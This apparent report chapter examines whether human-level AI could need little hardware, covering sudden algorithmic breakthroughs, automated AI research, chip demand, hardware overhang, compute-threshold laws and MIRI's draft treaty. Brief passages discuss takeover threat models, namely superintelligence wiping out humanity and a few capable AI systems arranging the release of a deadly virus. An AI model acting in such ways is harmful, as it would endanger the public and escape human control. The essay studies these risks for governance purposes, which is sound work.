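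Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. He expects most of the work to come before that, while the method still looks irrelevant. Language models became useful early by imitating text that people had written, but the method Byrnes expects would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. He thinks a system that can reach human understanding on its own needs little extra help to go further.

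Greenblatt doubts this for several reasons. The core of a language model is also simple, and he thinks a 30-page guide could explain it, yet it took many years of research to make the models as good as they are. He also expects developers to combine a new method with imitation, because that would give them useful results earlier. And programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level at chess and Go, with help from human games and rules of thumb.

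Byrnes disputes the point about imitation. People who hear a puzzling remark usually ask what it means, and Byrnes suspects that a mechanism making them repeat it instead would interfere with understanding it. He acknowledges that this is an argument from intuition. Developers have strong commercial reasons to try the combination, so we would probably find out quickly.

Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The team does this before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI, and with less computing power than 32 H100 chips. Those 32 chips can still do about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 30 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Greenblatt thought a large jump in methods alone was more likely, with a 10 percent chance that an advance worth at least two years of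 ordinary progress arrives suddenly before AI can do all AI research by itself.

### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems take over the search, the past speed of human researchers is a poor guide to how long the search will take. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

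In the same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work. Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Even at face value, the 26 percent figure implies only a modest speedup. If Claude did its share of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 percent at the old speed, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The speed rises sharply only when little is left for people to do. Research would go 10 times as fast with 90 percent of the work automated in this way, and 100 times as fast with 99 percent.

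Whether progress then speeds up by itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets it work twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each new doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, so the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on. The whole series would end within 48 months, although physical limits would stop it earlier. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting faster.

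The example leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and automated researchers would face the same shortage. The shortage would matter less if they were looking for a method for small machines.

Automated researchers would also have to look for the right kind of method. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new method in roughly the way that search engines and programming tools do. An automated researcher that is good at improving existing systems would bring cheaper language models sooner. It would bring a different kind of system sooner only if it could also come up with unfamiliar ideas and recognise a promising one from weak early results, and neither company's figure measures those abilities.

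### A proof that the search is hopeless?

Nobody can find the program by trying every possibility. A computer that tested a billion billion programs a second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10³⁵, enough to cover every program of 118 bits, or about 15 characters. Any practical search has to use information about which programs are promising, and machine learning gets that information from data.

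Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that this can't work either. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means the time required quickly becomes impossibly long as the situations become more complex. They accept for the sake of argument that a human-like program exists. They also let their imaginary engineer draw as many examples of situations and human responses as time allows, and the finished program only has to do noticeably better than chance.

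The proof proceeds by contradiction:

1. Assume that some learning method can always find such a program in a reasonable time.
2. Take a source of examples with yes-or-no labels, and ask whether some short program predicts every label or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Computer scientists have already proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.
3. Run the learning method on the source, and test the program it produces on new examples.
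4. If the program beats guessing, the first case holds. If it doesn't, the second does.

The learning method would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which most experts believe is impossible. So van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that the method can't exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof requires a method to succeed on every possible source of examples, including sources whose pattern is as hard to find as the pattern in a good code. An engineer only needs a method that succeeds on human behaviour, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as those sources. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely, and accounting for the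 fact that each learning system finds some patterns much more easily than others.

The objection is convincing. If one conceivable source of unlearnable labels were enough to rule out learning, the same reasoning would show that no network can learn to read handwritten digits, but LeCun's network learned to in 1989. The hardness results for approximate reasoning have the same gap.

A repaired proof would also have to cover specific problem sizes before it could help estimate dates. Intractability describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so a method can be infeasible for situations of unlimited complexity and still work for the ones a person meets in a lifetime. And a valid proof would count against learning on large computers as much as on small ones.

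## If modest hardware is enough, what changes for chip demand and regulation?

If someone found a program that does human-level work on a single graphics card, demand for chips could easily rise rather than fall, because AI systems would be cheaper. Rules on large computers would still address some of governments' concerns, even though human-level AI could run without them.

### One copy or millions

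The argument for modest hardware is about what it takes to run one copy of a system, and sometimes to train it, but chip sales also depend on how many copies people want to run. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. If a human-level system needed a thousand of them, the chips would cost $31 million, and few jobs are worth that. If it needed only one, the chip would cost less than many office workers earn in a year, and it could run day and night for several years.

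Suppose that a better method cuts the number of chips per copy by a factor of k, and the price per copy falls equally. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε stays constant, people buy k^ε times as many copies, so the number of chips in use changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). For a thousandfold fall in price:

| ε | Copies in use | Chips in use |
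|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as many | 3% as many |
| 1 | 1,000 times as many | The same number |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as many | 32 times as many |

Nobody knows ε for human-level AI, and it is unlikely to stay constant over such a large change. But values above 1 have precedents. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

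AI spending has also grown while AI has become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a network to recognise photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Yet OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023. These figures don't prove that lower costs caused the extra spending.

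### How many copies could today's chips run?

Josh You estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in May 2026, paid for by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. The estimate in January was 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

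An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count covers specialised AI chips from five large designers, so it leaves out gaming cards. It also includes some chips not yet installed and doesn't subtract chips no longer in use.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which happens to be Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. If every chip in the world's stock ran human-level systems and nothing else, the totals would be:

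| Chips per copy | FLOP/s per copy | Copies | Equivalent in people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10¹⁴ | 200 million | 840 million |
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 84 million |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 84,000 |

The last column assumes that a copy works at human speed for all 168 hours of the week. The table doesn't include memory limits, which could lower the numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a system with 100 gigabytes of knowledge wouldn't fit on one.

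At one chip per copy, the entire stock would do the work of only 2 or 3 percent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Giving each of 8 billion people a constantly running copy would require each H100 to run 400 copies, leaving each copy only 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fortieth of Byrnes's upper bound. So demand for chips could stay high even if each copy needed very little computing power, as long as people found enough work for the copies.

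Data-centre owners could still lose business. If a gaming card were enough, many people would run their own copy at home instead of renting one. Demand for training might also fall. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year went to research and training. At full speed, 1.7 million H100s could perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime in ten minutes.

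OpenAI's research would then need large clusters only if bigger systems or more experiments were still worth the money. The company is planning on the assumption that they will be, and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of a given amount of money buying better AI every year, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a system of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies already ahead, can train a better system with the same budget.

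For example, suppose that some ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP of training with present methods, and that each developer's budget in FLOP stays the same while methods improve:

| Developer | Budget in FLOP | Wait if efficiency triples each year | Wait if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| University group | 10²² | 10.5 years | 5 years |
| Hobbyist | 10²⁰ | 14.7 years | 7 years |

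By the time the hobbyist reaches the same ability, the company can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken 10³³ at the start. It still has a million times the hobbyist's budget, so it will probably discover the next ability first too. The gap may widen, because large companies have been increasing their budgets and keeping their best methods secret.

The leaders lose this advantage when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly helps. A small lead can still matter in direct competition, such as trading shares, where the slightly faster program makes the profit. Smaller developers can also avoid the wait if a company publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

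The years between the company's success and the hobbyist's give governments time to prepare, but a sudden discovery of the kind Byrnes expects could eliminate that time. If one published method cut the training requirement ten-million-fold, the company, the university group and the hobbyist could all start training on the same day. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

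### Would a late discovery be more dangerous?

According to the hardware overhang argument, the later the method arrives, the more computers there will be to run it. Shulman and Sandberg presented a version of this argument in a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), and Sandberg summarised it in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, so the system's influence can grow only as fast as people build chips. If a missing idea is the main obstacle, chips will keep getting better and more numerous while researchers look for it. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or faster ones, and society will have little time to react. Sandberg concluded that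 it is hard to argue consistently that the discovery will be both late and gradual.

Much depends on how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If researchers found the method five years from now, the stock could run:

| Growth of the stock | Copies at one chip each | Copies at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 20,000 |
| 30 percent a year | 74 million | 74,000 |
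| Tripling every year | 4.9 billion | 4.9 million |

Spending would probably run out long before the stock of chips had tripled five times, but even with slower growth, much more hardware would be available if the discovery came late.

The argument also depends on owners being able to switch their machines quickly to the new system. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) includes this condition in its definition of the term. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Five large cloud companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if Greenblatt is right that the first version of a new method will be very wasteful, even a large stock of hardware would run only a few copies at first.

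In 2010 Sandberg thought the evidence suggested that missing ideas were the bottleneck, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and AI hadn't improved nearly as much. Since then, larger networks have brought large improvements, so hardware was evidently holding back at least that kind of system. The overhang argument therefore applies more to a method nobody has found yet than to language models, which already use the biggest machines available.

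Some people conclude that it would be safer to develop human-level AI soon, before more chips exist. Others would rather slow the growth in chips. Sandberg mentioned the possibility of slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, but wondered who would want to.

Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the overhang already exists and that it is long past the point where it could be prevented. When he wrote in 2023, Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs. If each of those cards could run a human-level system, stopping chip production wouldn't make the technology controllable.

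His reply depends on his low estimate of the hardware needed. If each copy needs one chip, freezing the stock of chips today would still allow 20 million copies, more than the number of professional researchers in the world. If each needs a thousand chips, the same stock would allow 20,000. A freeze could then prevent far more than that from appearing all at once, and it would significantly slow the technology's spread.

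### Laws that count operations

Some governments use training compute to decide which AI models need special supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning. Their developers must report critical safety incidents, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

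American export controls restrict the sale of powerful chips to China and some other countries, whatever the buyer plans to train. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824. Its RTX 4090 scored slightly over the limit, so the company made a slower version for China. The government has since changed the rules several times.

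A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below both legal thresholds:

| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Would it catch a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Training operations | 10²⁵ | No, it is 10 times too small |
| California's law | Training operations | 10²⁶ | No, it is 100 times too small |
| US export controls of 2023 | Speed and precision of each chip | A score of 4,800 | No, they don't look at training |

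The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, but it first has to find out about the model. In its guidelines, it treats most language models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose models, so the developer of such a model would still have to provide some documentation.

Capable models already fall below the European threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

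If Byrnes is right that about 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train a human-level system, the EU would have to lower its compute threshold 500-fold to cover such a system. The threshold would then apply to many models that pose no special danger, and the Commission would have to supervise developers who had spent only a few thousand dollars on computing.

Export controls would also become much less useful for stopping a single project. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand gaming cards about four months at full speed, if they could work together without losing time. A country could buy that many cards legally, or smuggle in a few dozen H100s and train for a year. The controls could still limit how many copies of the system the country ran and how far it could go beyond the first human-level system.

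### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that tries to deal with better methods directly. They think superintelligence could wipe out humanity and want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further, because many of them are already public and nobody can take them back.

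To enforce this, every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many. The treaty would also limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of forty RTX 5090s. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone who secretly used a cluster of the permitted size to break the ban would make slow progress.

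But better methods would soon make those limits useless. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6

The hardware threshold would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in 14 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

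Their draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and more efficient chips. A new international body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to monitor. It could extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to today's networks if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

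The restrictions on research are essential to the plan if Byrnes is right. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. The limit on chips also wouldn't stop people from looking for better methods. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half the innovations he studied.

### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It would delay useful discoveries, including methods that save money and electricity by using less compute. Deciding which research to restrict would also be hard, because a better way to train a medical system might work just as well for a general one.

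American law has a disputed precedent for keeping algorithms secret. Since 1946 the government has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates freedom of speech. Algorithms would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, since thousands of people already publish research on them.

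It's also unclear whether anyone could enforce the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to today's methods, and that verifying a ban would be difficult. Byrnes worries about exactly these researchers, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he says that regulation of people who experiment with small models and publish the results is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

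He also sees a problem with public campaigns against large language models. Researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful can present themselves as the campaigners' allies, and he thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe their work makes AI safer.

Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and interview scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could give a few people far more power than any inspector would have. That answer will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive without the treaty. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is currently worried enough to sign it.

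### What rules on large clusters would still cover

Pilz and colleagues argue that supervising the largest computers remains worthwhile as methods improve. If bigger training runs keep producing more capable systems, a company will use the same efficient method as a hobbyist on a much larger scale. A method that reached human level with 10²⁴ FLOP would probably tempt someone to spend 10²⁶, and that run would come under the EU's rules. Regulators would then see the most capable systems first and could warn everyone else before similar abilities spread.

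How many copies someone can run also depends on how much hardware they have. A person with one gaming card might run one artificial scientist, but an organisation that wanted a million would need a data centre or a lot of rented chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down systems that cause harm.

Byrnes objects in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that some dangers depend on what a system can do, regardless of whether stronger systems exist. He thinks one or a few systems with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably arrange the release of a new deadly virus. The owners of stronger systems might be unable to prevent it, or might not try. He compares this to governments' failure to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though governments have plenty of intelligent advisers and far more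 power than any laboratory.

Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They say supervising large computers could address the most severe risks "at least for a time", but note that some dangerous tools may never need a large computer. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and similar programs might help someone design a biological weapon. They suggest controlling the other things an attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, and this check works however small the computer used to design the virus.
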